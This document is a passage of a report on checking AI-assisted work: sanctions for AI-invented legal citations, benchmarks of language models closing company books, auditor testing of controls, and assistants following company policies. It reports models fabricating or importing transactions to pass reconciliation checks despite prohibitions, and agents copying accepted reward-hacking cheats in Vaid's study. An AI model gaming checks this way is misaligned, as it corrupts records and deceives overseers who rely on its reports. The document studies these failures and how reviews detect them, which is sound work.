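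The exception in the Delaware rule could also become very wide. If a sensible policy and a training programme count as exceptional circumstances, many large firms could claim the exception, and Sullivan & Cromwell's safeguards would have looked at least as good on paper. Judges could keep the incentive but make the exception harder to claim with paperwork alone. They could ask a firm to show that its procedures normally lead a named person to check each filing, a test that Butler Snow's policy would probably have failed.

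### Whether penalties deter

Manasco chose not to fine the three lawyers, because she thought the number of cases proved that fines and embarrassment did not deter lawyers. She reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases.

Typical fines do look small beside the cost of checking. MacMull's hourly rate was $575. Suppose a lawyer values an hour at that rate and fears nothing except a $2,500 fine. An hour's checking is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a fine by at least

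575 / 2,500 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

If a sanction would instead cost $57,500 in lost work and reputation, a reduction of one percentage point is enough. Removal from a case and notices to clients are therefore likely to deter a calculating lawyer more than the fine does.

Penalties are also uncertain. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that recorded monetary sanctions in the United States have passed $1.15 million. That averages about $1,000 for each of the 1,100 American cases the article counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026. In August 2026 a federal judge in Delaware let a lawyer off with a warning because he understood how serious his mistake was (Choe-Groves, 2026).

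Even large penalties do not deter some lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) reproduces a Pennsylvania ruling on a lawyer who cited a made-up case after being penalized for doing the same. He had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. The judge had a standing order on the use of AI, but the lawyer argued that it did not clearly require human verification.

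He and Feldman are poor evidence about lawyers in general, because a lawyer who starts checking after one fine does not appear in a second ruling. The better measure would be the share of sanctioned lawyers who offend again. *Johnson v. Dunn* points to a different limit on deterrence. Two of the three lawyers did not know there was any AI output to check, so a harsher penalty for misusing AI would have influenced them only if it had made them check every citation.

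### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases held 87 cases on May 18, 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *“AI Hallucination Cases,” from Courts All Over the World* (2025). It held about 1,600 in June 2026 and 1,870 by August 11. The Straits Times reports that cases rose eightfold in a year. This growth may suggest that penalties have failed, as Manasco concluded from a much shorter list.

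The missing denominator is only part of the difficulty. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = F × e × d × r,

where F is the number of AI-assisted filings, e is the share containing false authority, d is the share of those that somebody detects, and r is the share of detected cases that reach the database. Penalties are meant mainly to reduce e. Suppose that in one year F triples, d doubles because judges and opponents have learned what to look for, and r rises by half because the database is better known. Those changes alone would multiply the count by nine. If the count rises only eightfold, e has fallen by about 11%.

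These multipliers are invented, but all three quantities have probably risen. Lawyers use AI more, and courts have begun to search for its mistakes. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court said in August that courts now have to verify references one by one. Publicity also leads people to submit cases to the database that nobody would have submitted in 2023.

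People representing themselves account for 60% of the American cases in Legal Reader's article and 83% of the Canadian decisions in Droit-inc's article. They have no licence to lose, so counting only lawyers' cases would be a fairer test of professional penalties.

*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The database's total can still rise because old cases stay in it. Canada has not seen the same decline. Droit-inc reports 104 decisions there for all of 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to late September.

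The worldwide fall is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that penalties work either. Better models or checking software could have reduced the errors, or judges could have stopped writing about minor ones. Counts for recent months may also still rise, because courts can take months to penalize false citations. Those in *Leiske* came to light in January, but Will did not impose the fine until November.

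### Orders about AI

Many courts have added their own written rules. Sugar (Mondaq, 2026) counts 797 court orders on the use of AI in filings, some of which require lawyers to disclose that they used it. Since June 15, 2026, Florida has required every signer to certify that someone has verified any AI-generated content. Judges can also impose such a duty on one person. In *An v. Archblock, Inc* (April 2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered a litigant who had cited false authority to certify his use of AI.

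A certificate adds little to the legal duty, since lawyers already vouch for a reasonable inquiry when they sign a filing. It might still remind a hurried lawyer to check, and a lawyer who signs a false one will find it harder to claim it was an oversight. But lawyers sign many routine statements, and a certificate doesn't show who read which case.

Researchers could measure the effect of Florida's change by checking every citation in random samples of filings from before and after June 15, then comparing any shift in the error rate with that in states that introduced no such rule. They would need to sample filings instead of counting reported cases, because a certification rule might also lead judges to look harder for errors, which could raise the number of reported cases even if the rule reduced errors.

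## Language models that close a company's books

A false citation can go unnoticed until somebody looks up the case. Bookkeeping has a more regular check, the monthly bank reconciliation, but a language model can pass it by making a false entry.

### A bank reconciliation

At the end of each month, a company closes its books. Its staff record any missing transactions, add accruals (costs the company has incurred but not yet paid or recorded), reconcile the accounts and produce financial statements. The next month starts from the closing balances, so an error in March carries over into April.

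The table shows a small company's bank account for March, in dollars, first in the company's ledger and then on the bank statement.

| Item | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Payment from customer A | +7,000 | +7,000 |
| Rent | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Payment from customer B, March 31 | +2,000 | – |
| Cheque to a supplier, March 30 | −1,500 | – |
| Bank fee | – | −40 |
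| Card payment | – | −860 |
| Closing balance | 24,500 | 23,100 |

Customer B's payment and the supplier's cheque have not reached the bank yet. They need no new entry, because the bank's balance will become 23,100 + 2,000 − 1,500 = $23,600 when both clear. The ledger balance must therefore fall by $900 to match.

The bank fee accounts for $40 of the $900 difference. The other $860 is a card payment that nobody recorded. Suppose it paid a supplier's bill from February, which the ledger still lists as unpaid. The correct entry removes the bill from the company's debts. A bookkeeper who doesn't look for the bill might record $860 of office supplies instead. The ledger would then show the correct balance of $23,600, but the company would have counted one cost twice and might pay the bill again.

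If x is the total of the new entries, the automatic check is

24,500 + x = 23,600.

Any entries that total −900 pass, even an invented refund that breaks the rule to explain every unmatched item.

### A year of real accounts

In July 2025, Penrose, a New York accounting software company, published AccountingBench, a test of whether language models could close a real company's books month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that Penrose used a year of financial data from a software business with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

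Members of the Penrose team described the set-up in an online discussion, which frontpage reproduces. The models could search the company's records and write and run their own programs. They also had the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions as examples. The team cleared each model's working context every month but let it look up its past decisions. The team told the models to categorise every transaction properly, take longer if necessary, and follow the company's established treatment unless they explained why it did not apply.

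The models also had to pass reconciliation checks, which compared the ledger with the bank statements and required the models to account for any difference. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Errors then accumulated, and the balances eventually differed from the accountant's by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

The models kept passing the checks even as their books became inaccurate. Penrose found that they invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers agree. One model, struggling with plus and minus signs, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The instructions explicitly prohibited this. In frontpage's copy of the discussion, a team member said that adding the prohibition reduced the behaviour at first, but that the models eventually ignored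 it. Claude and Grok were the most persistent in getting past the checks.

Later months were harder partly because of earlier errors. A model might find that its opening bank balance differed from the statement's by more than $100,000. It would then often do nothing, or make a first attempt without removing duplicates, which left the following month's books in a worse state.

Other mistakes could not have affected the bank check. Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, although earlier transactions showed how the company treated hosting. This error changes the company's profit margin on sales but not its cash balance.

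Penrose's claim that a human accountant would never behave as the models did seems too generous to humans. Bookkeepers call an entry that forces accounts to agree a "plug", and one participant in the discussion said such entries are really common. AccountingBench used the accountant's books as its standard, so it did not measure how often people take the same shortcut.

The test covered only one company. Penrose's chart showed the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably worse. Penrose may benefit commercially from evidence that general-purpose models cannot do accounting unaided. Much newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

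### Feedback that hid contradictions

AccountingBench did not compare models' behaviour with and without a reconciliation check, so it cannot show how much the check changed that behaviour. Tumpati and colleagues made this kind of comparison using their invented businesses.

The models had to report a balance sheet as well as journal entries. In one experiment, a program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's own entries, told the model where its reported totals differed, and gave it one chance to revise without revealing the right answer. A message might point out that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 when its entries implied $51,300.

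This feedback helped a great deal with ordinary bundles of documents. The share of fully correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. But some bundles contained a contradiction that made an honest reconciliation impossible, such as an invoice that charged no sales tax on the strength of an expired exemption certificate. The correct response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty. With feedback, the models identified fewer of these problems:

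| Model | Fall in contradictions correctly identified, in percentage points | Equivalent number out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 12 |

Gemini's fall after one round of feedback could have been due to chance. After a second round, the fall grew to about 22 points, which was statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues think that messages about mismatched totals pushed the models towards reconciling the figures when they should have questioned the documents.

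This is better evidence than AccountingBench that a partial automatic check can lead a model to focus on passing the check instead of following the rest of the policy. The models received precise information about one kind of error and none about the other, so they fixed the first kind, which doesn't require any intention to cheat. The sample of contradictions was small, though, and the experiment did not include GPT-5, the strongest model in the wider study.

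### Balances that agreed at zero

More recent models still make serious bookkeeping errors. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks set at month-end in ten invented companies. The researchers came from Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, and Ramp, which makes financial software. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, and an AI judge applied the rubrics. The judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of criteria.

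Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on the 61 reconciliation tasks. But it got the whole task right on only 9.5% of single attempts, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight attempts. A company that closes its books every month needs a model that is consistent across repeated attempts.

The models would fail less often at ordinary bookkeeping than they did on these tasks, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidates and kept those from the companies where three leading models had scored worst. The tasks still seem to have been reasonable. Independent experts solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers differed from the official ones on only 3 of 276 criteria.

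In one published example, two matching balances misled Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta. The task concerned a law firm that pays some costs on its clients' behalf and expects to recover them. Such costs belong in the ledger as an asset. The firm's schedule of these costs and the matching ledger account both showed a balance of $0. The model reported that the two reconciled and that the ledger needed no correction.

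The firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense instead of a recoverable cost. Because the fees were missing from both balances, the balances agreed. The model had found the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the money. It then treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong. The model met 11 of the task's 24 criteria.

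In another task, a donor had restricted how an organisation could use $15,000, and Claude Fable 5 released the money because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission. This breached a spending policy, but adding up the accounts would not reveal it.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that most were errors of reasoning. The models usually found the right documents but then applied the wrong figure or rule, or failed to carry forward a correct result they had already calculated. None of the 74 involved a failure to use the software tools, so better access to the accounting system probably would not have helped much.

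DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports more favourable results from the company's own test, in which the best model missed about one task in six. Newer versions did not always do better, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 75.3%. An employer that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its own tests before assuming the bookkeeping will improve.

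Neither result shows whether current models would drift over a year as the models in AccountingBench did. Every task in *APEX-Accounting* begins with a company's books at a fixed date, so a model never has to work with its own earlier mistakes.

### When agents see each other's work

A company might divide its close among several agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One could match payments while another prepares accruals. If they share records and one agent makes a false entry, the others may imitate it.

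In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads in this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and it also happens when developers train models. Vaid's 17 experiments used programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code written specially to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

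Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents also started cheating without seeing an example. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, even though their instructions still prohibited it.

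Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 34% of them still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Some agents may have cheated despite the label because a rejected cheat still shows them how to pass the faulty test.

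Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted or rejected, and 82% cheated when the record labeled it as accepted.

None of these tasks involved bookkeeping. The closest parallel is a reconciliation that cannot be balanced honestly because a document is missing, where the right response is to leave the difference open and report it. It is unknown whether agents would copy a false journal entry as readily as a piece of code. In AccountingBench, models were explicitly instructed to follow past treatment, which gave them a reason to look at earlier entries. If the ledger already contains a plug that passed the check, a model following that instruction could repeat it.

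Two of Vaid's smaller results are relevant to a single model that closes the books every month. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, so the example did not have to come from a teammate. But the effect of having seen a cheat almost disappeared when a fresh agent moved to a new problem with only another agent's notes. Clearing a model's context may therefore help, unless the model can still find the false entry in the ledger.

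The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company could not assume that every model would do the same, or that Opus 5.5 would do so in accounting work.

Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A company cannot write a hidden test for an invoice it has never seen, but it can trace a sample of entries back to their source documents, as auditors do, and prevent an agent from approving entries it posted.

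### Accountants who can overrule the software

Most companies that use AI in their accounts still have people who can reject its suggestions. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied this arrangement with a company that sells AI accounting software. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms.

Public Accountant reports that accountants who used the AI finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed. A more detailed ledger might separate hosting from other software costs, which makes it easier to see where money went. The ledger is more accurate only if the entries are in the right categories. Public Accountant also reports that quality did not fall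 and in many cases improved.

The software gave each suggested classification a confidence score. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the suggestion anyway. An article from Stanford's business school also found that junior staff accepted outputs flagged as uncertain, and adds that they gained less from using the software.

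A confidence score can direct an accountant to a doubtful entry even when the accounts balance. In the March example, a low score might flag the $860 entry for office supplies because it has no receipt. This helps only if the software gives wrong entries low scores and the accountant then looks for the supporting document.

The gains may be partly due to which firms chose to use the AI, since well-organised firms might adopt new software sooner and also close their books faster without it. For this reason, Choi and Xie planned a separate experiment in which about 300 accountants would do set tasks, some with AI and some without. The survey sample was not neutral either. Nine respondents worked for the software company and almost all the others used its products, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Even so, 62% of accountants were concerned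 about errors, CFO Dive reports.

Choi and Xie's results are compatible with the failures in AccountingBench. The accountants they studied used AI for parts of the job and could correct its errors before they carried over into the next month, whereas Penrose had the models keep the books on their own. But the time saved is a poor measure of how well people supervised the software, because accepting a doubtful entry is quicker than finding the invoice.

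## How auditors test whether a financial control was carried out

An accountant who approves an AI system's entries may have read the invoices or only clicked a button. Auditors had the same doubt about human bookkeeping long before language models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, requires public companies to address that doubt.

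GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, explains the two main duties in Section 404. Under Section 404(a), the managers of every public company must assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. Under Section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must test those controls and report on the managers' assessment. Many smaller companies are exempt from Section 404(b), including any whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million.

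A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as a manager's review of each monthly reconciliation. A company cannot describe its controls as effective if the auditor finds a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error large enough to matter to investors.

### Design and operation

Auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They test a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. For design effectiveness, they determine whether the control would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud if competent people with the right authority carried it out as written. For operating effectiveness, they determine whether such people did carry it out that way.

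At one small company, a clerk recorded an $860 card payment as office supplies, when it had paid a supplier's February bill. The bank balance still agreed with the books. If the company's policy gives the manager only the closing totals, the control fails on design, because the totals are correct despite the error. If the policy also gives her the bank statement, the list of unmatched items and the receipts, the control is probably well designed, but it fails in operation if she signs without opening them. Sullivan & Cromwell's separate review of citations may have failed in the same way.

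### Four ways to test a manager's review

AS 2201 lists four kinds of test, from the one that usually gives the least evidence to the one that gives the most:

1. **Ask.** The auditor asks the manager how she reviews a reconciliation and what she did the last time something was wrong. She could describe a procedure she never follows, so the standard does not accept questions alone as sufficient evidence.
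2. **Observe.** The auditor watches her do a review. This shows that she knows how, but she will probably take more care than usual with an auditor in the room.
3. **Inspect.** The auditor takes past reconciliations and looks for her signature, the date, the supporting documents and any queries she raised.
4. **Repeat the work.** The auditor reviews the same reconciliation from the original documents and compares the result with hers.

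In the $860 case, an auditor who only inspects the file finds a signed reconciliation that balances. If the auditor repeats the review and looks for a receipt for office supplies, they find the February bill instead and learn that the manager approved a false explanation.

A manager's signature is weak evidence of review because a manager can sign a reconciliation without reading it. A question about one payment or a correction dated before the approval is better evidence, because only someone who read the reconciliation would have left it. Courts ask lawyers for similar records when a brief cites an invented case.

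Even repeating the work can leave doubt about whether the manager reviewed a reconciliation. If the clerk who prepared it made no mistakes, the auditor will reach the same result as the manager whether or not the manager read anything. Reconciliations that contained an error when they reached the manager are the most informative, because the auditor can see whether she caught it.

Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on what the controls could have missed, whether or not a misstatement has occurred. An $860 mistake is therefore serious if it shows that the manager signs everything without reading it, because a much larger mistake would also have passed. But a control can lapse occasionally and still be effective.

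### Why the preparer should not approve

A clerk who both reconciles an account and approves the reconciliation can steal $300, record it as bank charges and sign off the result. If a second person has to approve it, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. A second person also helps catch honest mistakes, because someone who has misread an invoice once is likely to misread it again.

Some companies have too few accounting staff to divide the work. AS 2201 allows them to use other controls, which the auditor must evaluate. For example, the owner of a small firm might receive the bank statements directly and read them before the bookkeeper does.

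Division of duties needs an extra step when software prepares the entries. An accountant who can both edit the model's prompt and approve its output could loosen the rules and then approve whatever came through. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its work. (COSO is a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance bodies, and companies widely use its framework to assess their controls.)

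### What sixty clean reviews show

Suppose the company has grown and now reconciles 100 accounts a month, which makes 1,200 reviews a year. The auditor draws 60 of them at random and finds nothing wrong with any. As with a law firm's sample of past briefs, this puts an upper limit on p, the share of all reviews that are defective. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

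(1 − p)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%.

If a sample of 60 reviews contains no defective ones, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of all reviews were defective, which could still mean nearly 60 defective reviews in the year. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 60 would contain no defective reviews about 30% of the time. A single defective review in the sample would raise the upper limit from about 5% to about 7.7%.

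This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every defective review in the sample. Let r be the chance of recognising one. The sample then limits only the share of reviews that are both defective and recognisable, p × r, so the limit on p becomes

p < 4.9% / r.

An auditor who notices half of the defective reviews can rule out only defect rates above about 10%. One who notices a tenth of them, perhaps by checking little more than signatures, cannot rule out a rate of 45%. Sampling more reviews reduces sampling error but does not raise r, the share of defective reviews the auditor notices. Repeating the work does raise r, which is one reason it provides stronger evidence than inspection.

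An AI bookkeeper that makes a false entry to force accounts to balance lowers r, because the entry removes the discrepancy that would have attracted attention. Missing entries are hard to notice too. COSO describes a model that estimated a company's monthly costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched to quarterly bills, the model stopped recording the monthly cost. A reviewer who checked only the entries the model had made would have found nothing wrong. Staff caught the omission when they investigated changes in the month's figures.

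The calculation also depends on when the reviews took place. Suppose the company lets a language model do the reviews and the vendor updates it on October 1. About 15 of the 60 sampled reviews will come from the last three months. If all 15 are clean, the upper limit for the updated model is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/15</sup> ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The 4.9% limit still holds for the year as a whole, but the auditor's opinion is about the controls at year-end. If the auditor tested only in the summer, the sample contains no evidence about the updated model. AS 2201 therefore requires more evidence for the remaining months, and the amount depends partly on whether the controls have changed significantly. But the auditor has to know about the change, and COSO warns that models and prompts can change without visible notice.

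Under AS 2201, auditors generally treat an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, provided that the company controls access and changes to its systems. This makes sense for a conventional program, which handles identical inputs the same way. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one successful test is much weaker evidence about the next case. An auditor who treated the model as an ordinary automated control would probably test it too little.

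### Whether the rules made accounts more reliable

Every American public company must comply with Section 404(a), so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Some companies are exempt from Section 404(b), however, so researchers can compare companies whose auditors test their controls with companies where only managers are required to assess them.

In 2013, GAO found that companies exempt from having an auditor test their controls were generally more likely to restate their accounts, meaning to correct accounts they had already published. This would be expected if the auditor's tests prevented errors. But exempt companies are mostly smaller, and small accounting departments may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor tests their controls.

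GAO's 2025 review looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. GAO says the sample does not represent all public companies. Because it contains only companies that restated their accounts, it also cannot show how many errors the auditors' tests prevented.

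The cost is easier to estimate, although auditors do not usually list it separately from the rest of the audit. GAO found that total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, and then roughly levelled off. Smaller companies pay less in total than larger ones but more in proportion to their assets. Companies also pay for the time their staff spend documenting the controls and finding records for the auditor.

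Politicians have argued for years over whether requiring an auditor's report on controls is worth it. In 2011, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares. They found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of protection for investors, according to Claims Journal (2011). A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in June 2025. PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets* reports that its chair, Ann Wagner, called the auditor's report duplicative and said it discouraged companies from going public. David Scott, a Democratic member, replied that weakening the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would reduce investors' confidence, particularly in smaller companies. The House Financial Services Committee's record of the hearing, *Reassessing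 Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), shows that the members also had before them a draft bill to change the size thresholds.

Better data might not end the dispute, because even if auditors listed the cost of these tests separately, nobody could count the false accounts that companies would have published without them. The existing evidence moderately supports the view that outside testing makes accounts more reliable, but it gives very little idea of how much.

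### Official guidance on controls that AI performs

Regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI. In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said detailed requirements would be hard to write while the tools were changing so quickly (Soyoung Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). Dusza questioned whether managers even knew which of their suppliers' systems used AI.

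The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, followed with a formal statement on December 3. According to the Turkish news report *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (Para, 2026), companies mostly use AI for accounting research and reading documents, but some have begun using it to close the books and for internal control. According to the Chinese report *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (观点新媒体, 2026), Hohl said that managers cannot pass responsibility for the accounts to a technology supplier. They should review AI output more heavily until they have established that a system is reliable. After that, they may stop checking every output as it appears, but they must maintain human oversight.

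Hohl does not say what would establish reliability. COSO is more specific, and the evidence it expects depends on whether the company relies on the AI's output to show that a control works. Suppose an AI system matches journal entries to invoices. If the manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's output, the company is relying on the AI and should keep a record of the prompt, settings and model version, justify its sample sizes, and show how it resolved exceptions. If someone repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, COSO does not count this as reliance and accepts less evidence about the AI.

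COSO also describes a reconciliation system that posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Other items go to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person and a new sample afterwards. A new sample of 60 would bring the 18% limit in the October example back to 4.9%, if all 60 reviews were clean and the auditor could recognise a bad review.

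Financial Executives International's *FEI Releases "AI Framework* (2026) describes four methods that corporate finance chiefs have proposed: human review at important points, tests on data with known answers, comparison with a second model, and monitoring for unusual results. Tests with known answers seem the most useful because they measure how often the system misses an error, which a sample of real entries cannot do unless someone knows the correct answers. Comparison with a second model is weaker, since two models that misread an invoice in the same way will agree. The framework's contributors came from large companies that stand to save money by automating this work.

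The PCAOB has moved more slowly. Board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that it had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). By May 2026, the public had submitted dozens of comments urging the regulator to act on AI and other threats to audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

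In March 2026, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which covers the AI tools that auditors themselves use. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. One example in the guidance is a tool that evaluates a company's controls one at a time and then adds up the results. The tool has no instruction to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the whole system too highly. For instance, if the same manager signs every reconciliation without reading it, each control could look sound on paper even though they all fail for the same reason.

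Such a tool could remove sampling uncertainty by examining all 1,200 reviews instead of 60. But the FRC cautions that the evidence about each item may be less conclusive than in traditional audit work. In the terms used above, the auditor would accept a lower r in exchange for a larger sample. A tool that recognised only a tenth of defective reviews would miss about 54 out of 60, even after reading every file.

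## Company assistants given a written policy, with and without a separate checker

A test with known answers can measure how often a model breaks a policy without relying on an auditor to recognise each breach. Such tests are easier to write for customer service than for hiring, law or accounting. If an airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, a program can check whether the assistant made such a change. Researchers have therefore used company assistants to measure how well models follow a written policy on their own, and how much a separate checker helps.

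### Requests the company has forbidden

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, invented eight organisations, including a carmaker, a bank, a healthcare provider and a recruitment company. Each had a list of topics its assistant could discuss and a list of topics it could not. The carmaker's assistant, for example, could give crash-test ratings but could not mention other manufacturers. The researchers put these policies in the system prompt and sent the assistants 5,920 requests of four kinds:

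- plain requests for something permitted;
- permitted requests that look forbidden, as when someone describes a colleague's chest pain but only asks for the cardiac unit's phone number and entrance;
- direct requests for something forbidden, such as a diagnosis;
- disguised requests for something forbidden, which hide the same aim in an analogy, a hypothetical case or a long story.

Models wrote the requests, and other models checked that each belonged in its category. The table shows the percentage that each assistant handled correctly.

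| Model | Permitted | Permitted but looks forbidden | Forbidden, direct | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8 | 90.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3 | 82.6 | 39.6 | 18.6 |

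The paper's abstract reports that the models refused 13 to 40% of adversarial requests, but the detailed results show that this range applies to direct requests. The models refused only 3 to 20% of disguised ones.

The test may be somewhat harsh. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and an assistant scored a point on a forbidden request only if it explicitly refused, so a harmless change of subject counted as a failure. But this harshness probably does not explain most of the failures. In the failed responses to disguised requests that the researchers examined, the downloadable models mostly gave the forbidden content outright, while the commercial models mostly refused and then gave it anyway.

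Firmer wording did not help. When Choi and colleagues told five of the models to "immediately refuse to answer" forbidden requests, the refusal rate for direct ones changed by at most about two percentage points, and it fell slightly for four of the five models.

A separate filter had a much larger effect. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, checked each request before it reached the assistant and blocked those it classified as forbidden. With the filter, the assistants handled about 97% of direct forbidden requests correctly, and 54 to 61% of disguised ones. However, the rate of correct responses to permitted requests that look forbidden fell to between 35 and 38%. A healthcare provider using this filter could easily turn away the person asking for the cardiac unit.

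### Several rules in one request

Newer models seem much better at following one rule at a time. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as assistants for 30 invented companies. Many of the test requests involved both a permission and a prohibition. For instance, a customer with diabetes might ask about lunch products when one rule allows product descriptions and another forbids personal medical advice. The assistant should describe the products without giving medical advice.

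The researchers also split these requests into parts that each involved only one rule, and tested five of the models on both versions. Error rates were 2.4 to 4.2% with one rule and 15.9 to 49.3% with several. GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors on the requests with several rules.

More rules mean more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the increase. Nearly all the combined requests involved two or three rules. If a model mishandled each rule 4.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would get

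1 − 0.958³ ≈ 0.12, or 12%,

of three-rule requests wrong. Even GPT-5.5 did worse than that, so the models must have found it harder to apply the rules together.

The same method exposed errors in chatbots already in public use. Three city governments' chatbots gave wrong answers to a total of 44 out of 90 requests. The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so residents with ordinary questions would probably see fewer errors.

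### Succeeding on every attempt

An assistant that can change records can do more damage than one that only answers questions. *τ-bench* (2024) tests such assistants in simulated airline and retail customer service. A language model plays a customer with a goal and a personal history (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The assistant receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company, where the customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone setting. At the end, a program checks whether the company's records are correct. Some tasks also require the assistant to tell the customer certain things.

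*τ-bench* introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

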